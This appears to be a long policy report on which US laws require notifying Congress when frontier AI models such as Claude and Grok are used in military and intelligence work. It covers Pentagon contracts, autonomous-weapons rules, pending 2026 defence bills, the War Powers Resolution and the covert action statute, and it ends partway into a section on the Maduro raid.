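# Notifying oversight bodies when frontier AI is deployed in security settings

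## Frontier AI in military and intelligence work, and who is told about it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Because it is general-purpose, the same model can summarise a report, translate a recording, write software or draft a plan of attack, depending on what its user asks for. Governments now run such models on military and intelligence networks. US legislators are debating what the people who oversee those networks should hear about this use, when, and from whom.

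The debate is about notices, which are formal messages to an oversight body that something will happen or has happened. An oversight body is an institution outside the chain of command, such as a committee of Congress, that has a right to information about security activities. Giving notice is not in itself a request for the body's consent.

### How the models reached military networks

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers of frontier models, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department wanted to speed up its adoption of advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It reached agreements with eight companies in May 2026.

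On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

The department has not published a full list of what the models do. The best outline comes from Anthropic, which the Congressional Research Service quotes as listing intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Most of that is staff work, removed from the use of weapons. But press reports also say Claude was used in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and a frontier model was used in the air campaign against Iran that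 began the next month. In a sworn declaration in June, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated that a government version of Grok had contributed to workflows in the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI-enabled software platform. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), an article on the law and policy website Just Security, says those workflows were used to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. "Contributed to workflows" could mean anything from proposing a target to routine clerical work, and an overseer would want to know which.

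These facts became public through journalism and a lawsuit. The Wall Street Journal reported Claude's role in the Venezuelan raid. The declaration about Grok surfaced because of a lawsuit against xAI. A book by the journalist Katrina Manson, published in March 2026, revealed that the military had used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Congressional committees may have had classified briefings on some or all of this, but the public accounts mention none.

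### The overseers and what a notice is

In the United States the main oversight bodies are congressional committees. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write defence policy. Together with the appropriations committees, which control funding, they make up the "congressional defense committees", which receive most of the notices the Pentagon must send by law. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the other spy agencies. The NSA is also part of the Department of Defense, so both sets of committees have jurisdiction over a model running there. Inspectors general work inside the departments but independently of their management. They can audit a programme themselves, whereas committees depend largely on what officials choose or are obliged to tell them.

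Requiring officials to notify an overseer is weaker than requiring its approval, because they can proceed without its agreement. A proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed falls between the two. It would exempt certain weapons from legal and review requirements if the defence secretary finds them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives and humans supervise them continuously. The department would have to notify Congress of the intended use, and the exemption would hold only if Congress did not object.

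In a consultation, officials ask for views before they decide, and remain free to ignore them. A periodic report is due on a set date, whether or not anything has happened, while a notice is due when a trigger occurs, meaning the event or decision that creates the duty to send it. This difference matters in practice for frontier models because developers release new ones many times a year, and an annual report may well describe a model that the department has already replaced.

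A notice is also different from public disclosure. It may go to a handful of legislators in a secure room, and even an unclassified notice reaches the public only if somebody releases it. An incident report covers something that has gone wrong with an AI system, so a committee could receive every such report and still not know which systems are in use and working as intended.

### The double black box

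Overseers have to contend with both secrecy and AI systems whose recommendations are hard to explain. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes both problems in *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay that previews her book on the subject. The outer box is national security decision-making. Classification hides it from the public, courts mostly defer to the executive, and Congress tries to act as a check on everyone else's behalf with thin staffing and limited expertise. The inner box is the AI system. Its users, and generally its programmers, cannot tell why it produced a given recommendation. A developer can inspect every number inside a model, but nobody has a dependable way to work out its reasons from those numbers. As a result, even the officials who make a decision with the system's help cannot fully explain it.

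Suppose a model sifts satellite images and intercepted calls and marks a building as an arms depot. An officer reviews the entry and approves a strike, but the building turns out to be a clinic. A committee asking whether the strike was lawful has to establish what the officer had reason to believe. The officer believed the model's output, but nobody can confidently reconstruct the grounds for that output. This also makes it harder to judge whether the decision was sensible on the evidence and who should answer for the mistake, and harder for the government to justify itself afterwards. Deeks argues that AI compounds existing oversight problems, and she says explicitly that this implies no bad faith by officials.

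Outsiders cannot tell whether an AI model contributed to the strike that hit an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the Iran campaign, when US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets. No official has publicly blamed an AI error. Reporting cited in a Just Security article on civilian protection suggests that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, and the Pentagon had not publicly concluded its investigation when the article appeared.

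A notice that a model is being used in target development won't tell a committee why the model selects one building over another, but the committee will know whom to question and which records to request. Without the notice, it would not know to ask at all. Deeks would prefer a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law that governs covert action. If legislators cannot agree on one, she argues, they should at least require reports to Congress. She also suggests a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, which would help because the recipients of notices may not understand them. The idea has some support in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee, lost a contest for the Democratic leadership on December 1, 2026 to Chuck Schumer, who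 has not said where he stands.

### What US law requires now

The notice duties Congress wrote specifically for military AI concern autonomous weapons and depend on a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is looser than manual control, because a human may assess the situation, decide to send the weapon, and leave the rest to the machine.

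Senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

Congress has attached three duties to the directive, one a year:

- Under section 251 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, the secretary must tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, describing the change and giving the reasons for it.
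- Under section 1066 of the 2025 act, the department owes the committees an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- Under section 1061 of the 2026 act, it must notify them in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive. The notice must be unclassified, though it may carry a classified annex, and must give the rationale, the weapon or technology concerned and the expected duration.

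All three operate after the fact. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that none of them requires the department to send another notice when a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and that the annual reports might also omit waivers from earlier years. They propose that the department send an update whenever it extends a waiver, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

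The larger gap is that these requirements will seldom apply to a frontier model. A chatbot that ranks targets for an officer, who then passes one to a pilot, is not a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April 2026 that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model within an autonomous weapon system. As far as is publicly known, then, the department has had no reason to send a notice under section 1061 about the models it uses most widely.

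The same briefing slightly overstates the point when it says that Congress has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability. Section 1533 of the 2026 act requires the department to set up a team to build a common framework for assessing its AI models, and to brief the defence committees within 30 days of certain milestones. Those milestones track the team's progress, so putting a particular model into service does not trigger a briefing. The framework is not due until June 2027, and the assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028. A system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users a year in the department and is not still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential roles, may have only a few users. The objection seems worth pressing, since a system used by a small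 planning cell could fall below the threshold while an office assistant for writing emails would easily meet it.

Another clause shows that the public may be unable to tell whether the department has followed an order from Congress. Section 1535 gave the department until April 1, 2026 to create a steering committee on advanced AI, but by June 30 no public document showed whether the committee existed. The department did not have to report that it had set up the committee, only to deliver the committee's findings by the end of January 2027. Senator Jim Banks had already written to Hegseth in March to request a briefing.

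### The June 2026 memorandum

The executive branch's rules changed in the same months. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), addressed to 15 officials, all in the executive branch. It replaced the Biden-era memorandum NSM-25. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The new memorandum gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. It also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires him to review it every year.

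The published accounts describe reporting duties that run upward within the executive branch. The White House statement quoted by Gokmen (2026) in *Trump signs 'historic directive' on AI in National Security Enterprise* promises accountability "under the Constitutional chain of command", meaning to commanders and finally to the president. Agencies must also ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or modify a system that US forces depend on. Neither Gokmen nor Basumallik and colleagues mention a new duty to tell Congress when a model goes into use. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

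A presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute, however, so section 251 still applies. The 90 days from June 5 ended on September 3. Whenever Hegseth changes the directive, he has 30 days to inform the defence committees, and the annual review could produce a new notice each year. The committees would learn that the policy has changed and why, but not which models the department is running under it.

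### The pending bills

Several senators have proposed bills that would go further. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act includes a duty to notify Congress of certain high-consequence uses of AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act relies mainly on three prohibitions, covering nuclear launch, domestic surveillance and lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The other bills deal mainly with testing, command responsibility and training.

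None of these bills needs to pass on its own to have an effect, because Congress enacts a National Defense Authorization Act almost every year and members add many measures to it that would not pass separately. The Senate's version for fiscal year 2027, listed as S. 4784 in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, already contains a good deal of the senators' text.

| Bill | Sponsor | Date | Status on December 5, 2026 |
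|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) | Slotkin | March 2026 | Pending; its three prohibitions are in the Senate authorisation text, without her waiver |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) | Gillibrand | June 2, 2026 | Pending; the Senate text omits its ban on AI in nuclear targeting |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | June 8, 2026 | Pending; main basis of the Senate text |
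| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | By June 2026 | Pending |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | By June 2026 | Pending; substantial parts are in the Senate text |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | By June 2026 | Pending; in the Senate text |
| Defence authorisation act, Senate version (S. 4784) | Armed Services Committee | Committee markup ended June 10, 2026 | No Senate passage; under negotiation with the House |
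| Defence authorisation act, House version | Armed Services Committee | Committee approval June 5, 2026 | Passed the House in July; under negotiation with the Senate |

The Senate authorisation text leaves much less to the Pentagon than the House text does. Its section 1647 would write the directive's review process into law, sort autonomous weapons and targeting AI into two tiers of risk, and create a repository of failures. The House text would have the department rewrite the directive within a year. But section 1524 of the House text is broader in one respect, because the new policy would have to cover AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, a description that fits a frontier model in a planning cell rather well. If the directive came to cover such systems, a waiver for one would presumably fall under the existing notice duty in section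 1061, but an ordinary approval still would not.

The Senate text could have the opposite effect. It does not address the directive's waiver process, and Basumallik and colleagues think it unclear whether waivers would survive the new standards. If they did not, the duty to report them would be moot.

Both versions also provide for recording AI failures, the House version through an incident and vulnerability reporting programme within the department (section 1502). This is the most likely area of agreement on reporting, but it concerns incidents rather than deployment. Neither Liang's nor Just Security's account of the two texts describes a clause that would require the department to tell Congress solely because it had deployed a frontier model.

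As of December 5, 2026, the act was unfinished, so nobody can yet say which AI provisions will survive. Williams (2026) reported in July, in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, that the House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version the same month over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Staff from the two chambers still began reconciling the texts in September. In mid-November the law firm Holland & Knight, writing in The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), still thought enactment likely. Its list of the main unresolved issues included total spending, Iran, acquisition rules, shipbuilding and the department's name, but not AI oversight. That may mean the negotiators disagree little about AI oversight,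 or that they could easily trade it away.

Every bill in the table lapses if it has not become law when the present Congress ends in early January. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then decide what to bring back. Government funding runs out on December 11, and on December 2 lawmakers were discussing whether to fold the defence act into a stopgap spending bill, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits*. Three days later, members were still fighting over the defence act's provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. The duties under sections 251, 1066 and 1061 are already law and stay in force whether or not these bills pass.

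## Existing duties to report military, cyber and covert operations

The duties on autonomous weapons are recent additions to a body of notification law that Congress has been building since 1973. Most of the older laws concern operations, such as a raid or a break-in to a foreign network by US forces, which officials must report to Congress within a fixed time afterward. None of the main provisions mentions AI, but officials may have to report an operation that they planned with a frontier model even when they need not report the model itself.

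The U.S. Code compiles federal statutes by subject, and the title an activity falls under largely determines which committees are told about it and when. Title 10 governs the armed forces, and Title 50 contains the main rules for the intelligence agencies. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) explains that agencies acting under Title 50 generally tell the intelligence committees about each activity beforehand, while the Department of Defense, acting under Title 10, generally tells the armed services committees once an operation has begun, often in a briefing on a larger campaign. The War Powers Resolution is an exception because it is in Title 50 but deals with the armed forces.

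### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in November 1973 over President Richard Nixon's veto. The Vietnam War had made Congress more concerned about presidents using force without its authorisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025).

The War Powers Resolution begins by requiring the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending US forces into hostilities or into situations where hostilities are clearly imminent. The president must then keep consulting Congress until the forces are out. The resolution sets no deadline or required form for these consultations.

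The written report is more specific. Unless Congress has declared war, the president owes one within 48 hours of sending forces:

- into hostilities, or into a situation where their imminent involvement in hostilities is clear;
- into a foreign country's territory, airspace or waters while equipped for combat, except purely for supply, replacement, repair or training;
- in numbers that substantially enlarge a combat-equipped US force already in a foreign country.

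The report goes to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, the senator who presides when the vice president is absent. It must give the circumstances that made the move necessary, the legal authority for it, and the estimated scope and duration of the hostilities. The president must report again at least every six months while the forces remain engaged.

The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit applies only when forces are sent into actual or imminent hostilities. The 60 days run from the day the president submits the required report or the day it was due, whichever is earlier, so a president gains no time by withholding it. After 60 days the president must stop using the forces unless Congress has declared war, specifically authorised the action, extended the period by law, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the United States. The president can extend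 the period by up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

A War Powers report therefore starts a legislative timetable, unlike the other notices described here. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional priority procedures for joint resolution or bill*, if a member introduces a measure to authorise the fighting at least 30 days before the limit expires, the committee must normally send it to the full chamber within days, and the chamber must then vote within three days. Congress can also order the forces out early. It was originally meant to do this by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature, but a Supreme Court decision cast doubt on whether that method is constitutional. In 1983 Congress added a fast Senate procedure for joint resolutions, which the president can veto.

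The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". The House report on the original measure, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, defined the word broadly to include a confrontation in which nobody had fired but there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. Even on that reading, the reporting triggers concern the movement of troops, so loading a model onto a military network would not require a report, although an attack that officers planned with the model might.

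A long campaign can include many attacks after the president's first report. Congress dealt with this in December 2023 through a separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Report on hostilities involving United States Armed Forces* (section 1543a). Within 48 hours of any incident in which US forces are involved in an attack or hostilities, the president must report to the four defence committees and the two foreign affairs committees. President Joe Biden delegated the task to the defence secretary in February 2024. Each report must state:

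- the legal authority under which the forces were operating;
- the date, place and duration of the incident, and the other parties involved;
- the US forces involved and their mission;
- the number of combatant and civilian casualties.

No report is due if the president has already reported the incident under the War Powers Resolution within 48 hours, or had told Congress beforehand that the forces would be operating under a specific statutory authorisation. The report must give many details of a strike, including how many civilians it killed, but not the weapons or software that the forces used. The president may add "any other information" that seems appropriate, and so could mention an AI model.

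Section 1549, a nearby provision, requires the president to report by March 1 each year on the legal and policy frameworks for using military force, and to notify Congress within 30 days of changing them. These duties do not depend on a particular operation. Under the U.S. Code, the annual report covers any change in the criteria for treating a person or group as lawfully targetable or as a high-value target. A new policy on letting AI models nominate targets might change those frameworks, but using a model to apply the existing criteria faster and to many more people probably would not.

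### Sensitive military operations

Section 130f of Title 10 concerns individual operations that a War Powers report might describe only in general terms. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees in writing, promptly and no later than 48 hours after a "sensitive military operation". The U.S. Code defines this as:

- a lethal or capture operation that targets specific individuals, whether US forces conduct it or a foreign partner does so in coordination with them;
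- an operation by US forces in self-defence or in defence of foreign partners;
- an operation by US forces to free a person from the control of hostile foreign forces.

Section 130f's definition does not cover a strike on an arms depot that targets no specific person and is not an act of self-defence. The section may therefore leave out much of an air campaign against military installations, even if a model proposed every target.

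Congress has changed the definition several times, so older summaries can be misleading. The 2013 original covered only lethal and capture operations outside the United States and outside theatres of major hostilities, and it did not set a notice deadline in hours. Congress added the 48-hour limit in 2016. In 2018 it exempted all operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. That exemption covered the 2019 Maven-assisted raid on al-Baghdadi in Syria, so section 130f did not require the department to notify the committees of the raid. In December 2021 Congress removed the exemption and added rescue operations, and the current text has no geographic exceptions.

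Congress also did not specify what the notice must contain. It told the secretary to write procedures for complying, send them to the committees, and give 14 days' warning before changing them. The military reportedly used Claude in the Maduro raid. If the department conducted the raid under Title 10, it looks like a sensitive military operation because it targeted a specific person for capture. Section 130f would then require a notice of the raid, but the notice would not have to mention Claude.

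If news of a sensitive operation leaks, the secretary must do everything practicable to tell the committees immediately. An official can do this by telephone but must send a written notice within 48 hours. The same rule applies to the cyber duties described below.

Section 130f also contains two duties that reach beyond single operations. The secretary must "periodically" brief the committees on the personnel and equipment assigned to sensitive operations. A committee could argue that an AI system is equipment, though the word fits a drone more naturally than a chatbot, and the lack of a fixed interval makes the duty hard to enforce. The secretary must also notify the committees within 48 hours of designating a foreign partner force as one that US troops may defend. That designation can last through many operations or none. (This clause still refers to a paragraph that Congress renumbered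 in 2021, but its meaning is clear enough.)

### Sensitive cyber operations

Congress created a parallel duty for cyber operations in 2017, now section 395 of Title 10. The defence secretary again has 48 hours after the operation to notify the defence committees in writing, and again follows procedures that the secretary writes. The trigger is more complicated. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations*, an offensive or defensive operation counts if it meets all of these conditions:

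- The US armed forces carry it out.
- They intend a cyber effect, such as disabling a network, against a foreign terrorist organisation or a country with which US forces are not in hostilities, or with which the United States has not publicly acknowledged hostilities.
- Its assessed risk is medium or high for collateral effects, intelligence gain or loss, political retaliation, or unintended detection. Failing that, the secretary can decide that it belongs in the category anyway.

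The second condition means that a cyberattack on a country that US forces are openly fighting requires no notice under section 395. The third makes the duty depend on risk ratings that the executive branch produces itself. If an officer uses a frontier model to find a flaw in a foreign ministry's network and write code that exploits it, the department must notify the committees only if at least one rating is medium or higher. Even then, the section does not require the department to explain that a model wrote the code.

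The two exceptions are training exercises to which every affected country has consented, and covert actions, which have their own rules. The current definition dates from January 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists no later change to it among the act's main cyber and AI measures.

Operations that don't require the 48-hour notice should still come up in a quarterly briefing. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) describes a duty under section 484 of Title 10 to brief the defence committees on all offensive and significant defensive cyber operations of the previous quarter. The briefing covers the command involved, the operations, the legal authorities, the main difficulties and the readiness of the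 cyber force. It would include the officer's low-risk break-in, up to about three months after it happened. A committee member could then ask what part AI had played.

### Cyber weapons

One of the two duties in section 396 of Title 10 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of the military using a cyber capability as a weapon. It has the same exceptions for exercises and covert action as the laws above. As worded in the U.S. Code, the duty covers only a capability that a military department "has approved" as lawful under international law. Read literally, section 396 would not require a notice if the military used a tool that nobody had reviewed, although section 395 might require one for the operation.

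The other duty applies every quarter, whether or not an operation has taken place. The secretary must send the committees the aggregated results of the military departments' reviews of whether cyber capabilities intended for use as weapons are legal under international law. The military may use a capability repeatedly, or keep it for years and never use it, so the committees can learn about a weapon's legality before its first use.

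This makes section 396 the closest of these military laws to requiring notice that a system is available, though the notice is weak. "Aggregated" results could be little more than totals, with no description of any particular weapon. The reviews concern legality, so an unreliable tool could pass. Congress also did not define a cyber capability "intended for use as a weapon" in the section. A frontier model that can write attack code can also write emails, so the department could reasonably argue that only the finished code is the weapon and that the model itself never needs a review under this heading.

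The 30-day notice of waivers for autonomous weapons also applies to a system. Congress codified it as section 130g of Title 10, *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance*. But a waiver is an exception to the normal approval process, while the quarterly results under section 396 should include weapons that went through that process.

### Covert action

The covert action statute, section 3093 of Title 50, requires earlier notice than the military laws and gives Congress more rights afterwards. *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023) proposes it as a model for AI. A covert action is meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the US government's role hidden or unacknowledged. The statute applies to every department, although the CIA is the agency most associated with covert action.

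Before the mid-1970s, presidents had no statutory duty to inform Congress of covert actions. The Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974 barred spending on a covert action without a "finding", the president's formal decision that the action is important to national security. DeVine traces later revisions to two episodes. President Jimmy Carter did not tell Congress before the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980, and Ronald Reagan's administration did not disclose that it had diverted money to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua from arms sales to Iran.

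The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* currently requires the president to find that a covert action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The finding must be in writing. In an emergency the president can decide first, but someone must record the decision at the time, and the written finding must follow within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve an action that has already happened or authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute. Agencies may not spend money on a covert action until the finding exists.

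The finding must name every government agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it. It must also state whether the president expects to use third parties. Contractors do not count as third parties, so a developer that supplies a model under a government contract need not appear in the finding, even if the operation depends heavily on its model.

Ordinarily, the president must report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the action begins. If "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential to limit access, the president may instead inform eight people, known informally as the Gang of Eight:

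- the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees;
- the Speaker and minority leader of the House;
- the majority and minority leaders of the Senate.

The president can add other congressional leaders. The eight must receive written reasons for the restriction, while the other committee members are told that a restricted finding exists and given a general description of it. Within 180 days, the president must either give both full committees access to the finding or give the eight new reasons for restricting it. The president must also record who received the finding and when, which should make it harder to dispute later what Congress knew.

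The statute also allows for cases in which the president does not report a finding to anyone in Congress beforehand. The president must then inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion", with no limit in days, and explain the lack of prior notice. The Congressional Research Service conflates this with notice to the eight leaders, but the two are separate in the statute, since telling the eight before the action begins is prior notice.

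After the finding is reported, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every agency involved must still keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of covert actions, including significant failures. They must also give either committee any information or material on covert action that it requests for its work, including the legal basis. Both duties apply only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters, so officials can cite this wording to justify withholding information. Even so, the duty to keep informing Congress while an operation continues is stronger than anything in the military laws above.

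The president must also give written notice of any significant change to an approved covert action, and of any significant undertaking under an existing finding. The recipients and timing are the same as for the finding itself. In deciding whether an undertaking is significant, the president must consider whether it:

- involves a significant risk of loss of life;
- requires wider authorities, including for research, development or operations;
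- costs a significant amount of money or other resources;
- requires a separate notice under the intelligence funding rules;
- creates a significant risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods;
- could foreseeably do serious damage to diplomatic relations if it leaked.

Suppose the CIA has spent two years placing unattributed articles in foreign newspapers, and now wants a frontier model to write thousands a day. The greater volume might raise the diplomatic risk enough to require notice. If the agency replaced one model with a newer one, it could more easily conclude that nothing significant had changed. The president judges whether a change is significant, and the statute does not list new technology as a factor.

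### Secret activities outside the covert action statute

Much secret work needs no finding because the definition of covert action excludes activities whose primary purpose is to gather intelligence, as well as "traditional" military activities and routine support for them. Congress did not define traditional military activities in the statute, but a 1991 conference report described them as activities under a US commander, connected with anticipated or ongoing hostilities in which the overall US role is or will be public. The same hidden act could therefore require a finding if the CIA carried it out on its own, but not if the military did it to prepare for a campaign.

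The House intelligence committee complained in 2009 that the Pentagon labeled operations as battlefield preparation where "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation might one day exist". Congress nonetheless widened the exclusion for cyber operations in 2018 by declaring that clandestine military activities in cyberspace count as traditional military activities. The conferees thought doubts about whether such operations needed a finding had held the Pentagon back. These operations now fall under the after-the-fact reporting duties in Title 10, so Congress in effect gave up prior notice to let the military act faster.

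Section 3092 of Title 50 requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees fully and currently informed of their intelligence activities other than covert action, including significant ones that they anticipate. An internal directive, Intelligence Community Directive 112, gives examples of what they should report. According to the Congressional Research Service, these include the "deployment of new collection techniques" that depart significantly from earlier activities. This comes closer than anything in the main statutes to a duty to report that a new tool has gone into service. However, the agency decides whether an activity is reportable, and it generally has 14 days from that decision to send a written notice. The example also covers only collection, so a model that summarises intercepts the NSA already holds would have to qualify under a broader heading, such as an activity with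 a major expected impact on national security.

In December 2025, Congress amended a related NSA reporting duty through section 6802 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The duty applies when an action or inaction by the agency significantly changes how much intelligence it collects on a foreign country, organisation or senior leader. It also covers significant changes in how the agency shares intelligence with other countries. The notice must summarise the change and its cause. If a model enabled the NSA to collect far more on a particular government, the notice should therefore list the model as the cause, but the duty would arise only after collection had increased.

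### The duties compared

The table lists the main current duties. All but one arise from a particular operation or the decision to start one. Even a covert action that runs for years has a dated presidential approval, and Congress can ask what that approval authorised. The exception, quarterly legal reviews of cyber weapons, arises from the capability itself.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required contents | Main exceptions |
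|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers report (50 U.S.C. 1543) | Forces enter hostilities, enter a foreign country equipped for combat, or substantially enlarge a combat force there | Within 48 hours, then at least every six months | Speaker of the House and president pro tempore of the Senate | Circumstances, legal authority, estimated scope and duration | Declared war; deployments solely for supply, replacement, repair or training |
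| Incident report (50 U.S.C. 1543a) | An attack or hostilities involving US forces | Within 48 hours | Defence and foreign affairs committees | Legal authority, date, place, duration, parties, forces, mission, casualties | Incidents in a timely War Powers report; forces under a specific authorisation reported in advance |
| Sensitive military operation (10 U.S.C. 130f) | A lethal or capture operation against specific individuals, a defensive operation, or a rescue | Within 48 hours | Defence committees | No list; the secretary sets procedures | None listed |
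| Sensitive cyber operation (10 U.S.C. 395) | A military cyber operation outside acknowledged hostilities that carries medium or high risk, or that the secretary selects | Within 48 hours | Defence committees | No list; the secretary sets procedures | Exercises with consent; covert action |
| Cyber weapon, use (10 U.S.C. 396) | Use as a weapon of a capability approved as lawful | Within 48 hours | Defence committees | No list; the secretary sets procedures | Exercises with consent; covert action |
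| Cyber weapon, legal review (10 U.S.C. 396) | Legal reviews of a capability intended as a weapon | Every quarter | Defence committees | Aggregated results of the reviews | Exercises with consent; covert action |
| Covert action (50 U.S.C. 3093) | A presidential finding, a significant change, or a significant undertaking | Before the action begins; otherwise "in a timely fashion", with reasons | Intelligence committees, or eight congressional leaders | The finding, including the agencies and any third parties involved | Intelligence gathering; traditional military, diplomatic and law enforcement activities; routine support |

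## What counts as a deployment that must be notified

Most existing duties to notify are triggered by operations. A law on frontier models would need a different trigger, because making a model available on a military network is more like installing a phone system than launching a raid, in that nobody knows on the first day what people will end up using it for.

### How a deployment differs from a military action

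A raid or a strike has a date, a place and an order behind it, and at some point it is over. The campaign against Iran even has an official end. In a letter of May 1, 2026, the White House (2026) told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated", since the two sides had not exchanged fire after April 7. The military's use of AI carried on. In June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, stated under oath that users of the Maven Smart System were processing nearly two billion tokens a day on the department's top-secret network, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and Stanley put the daily total at up to six million pages. The department also plans to keep Maven. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place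 in the budget, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

A deployment also serves many missions at once. Stanley listed "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment" as the work Grok supports inside Maven. When the CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, announced its contracts with frontier developers in 2025, it expected the models to serve business systems as well as warfighting and intelligence. In Maven, one officer can compare aircraft for a strike while another uses a language model to help search a library of rules on sharing intelligence with allies. A notice that "Maven uses a frontier model" would cover both uses, but a committee would learn little about either from it.

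The model may change while the rest of the deployment stays the same. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the Marine Corps kept Maven but stopped using Claude in it. The Pentagon wants such swaps to be easy. An official told DefenseScoop that it was building an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier. A federal judge has since ruled that the department's action against Anthropic was illegal, so Claude could conceivably return. Developers also upgrade their own models. Stanley told the court that the department would suffer if xAI could not keep improving the government version of Grok, so the model a committee hears about in January may have been replaced by the summer, perhaps by one with the same name.

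Drift in how a model is used is probably the hardest feature to write into a law. Many people in the department first use a frontier model as an office tool. In December 2025 Hegseth told all staff to log in to GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose AI platform, and to "incorporate it into your workflows immediately". Maven goes further, because Palantir, the data company that builds it, gives users tools to make their own AI assistants and functions without writing code. An analyst can therefore put a model to a new use without a contract, a purchase or a decision by anyone senior.

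Outsiders cannot see when a new model is added to a classified network, unlike a raid, which brings explosions, closed airspace and a protest from the other government. Users of the network see a new item in a menu, and they can be confused too. When GenAI.mil appeared on screens, at least one senior army official wondered whether hackers had created the pop-up, according to Fortune (2026), even though the department was promoting the system on social media.

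Deployments leave dated paperwork, such as contracts and security approvals, and Congress could make any of these documents trigger a duty to notify. But the paperwork usually comes before anyone has settled what the model will do. An agreement to allow Grok on classified systems, for example, covers both recruitment and targeting.

### The Maduro raid

US special operations forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on January 3, 2026. Some members of Congress complained that nobody had notified them beforehand, according to the Congressional Research Service. The president submitted his War Powers report on January 5, within the 48-hour limit.

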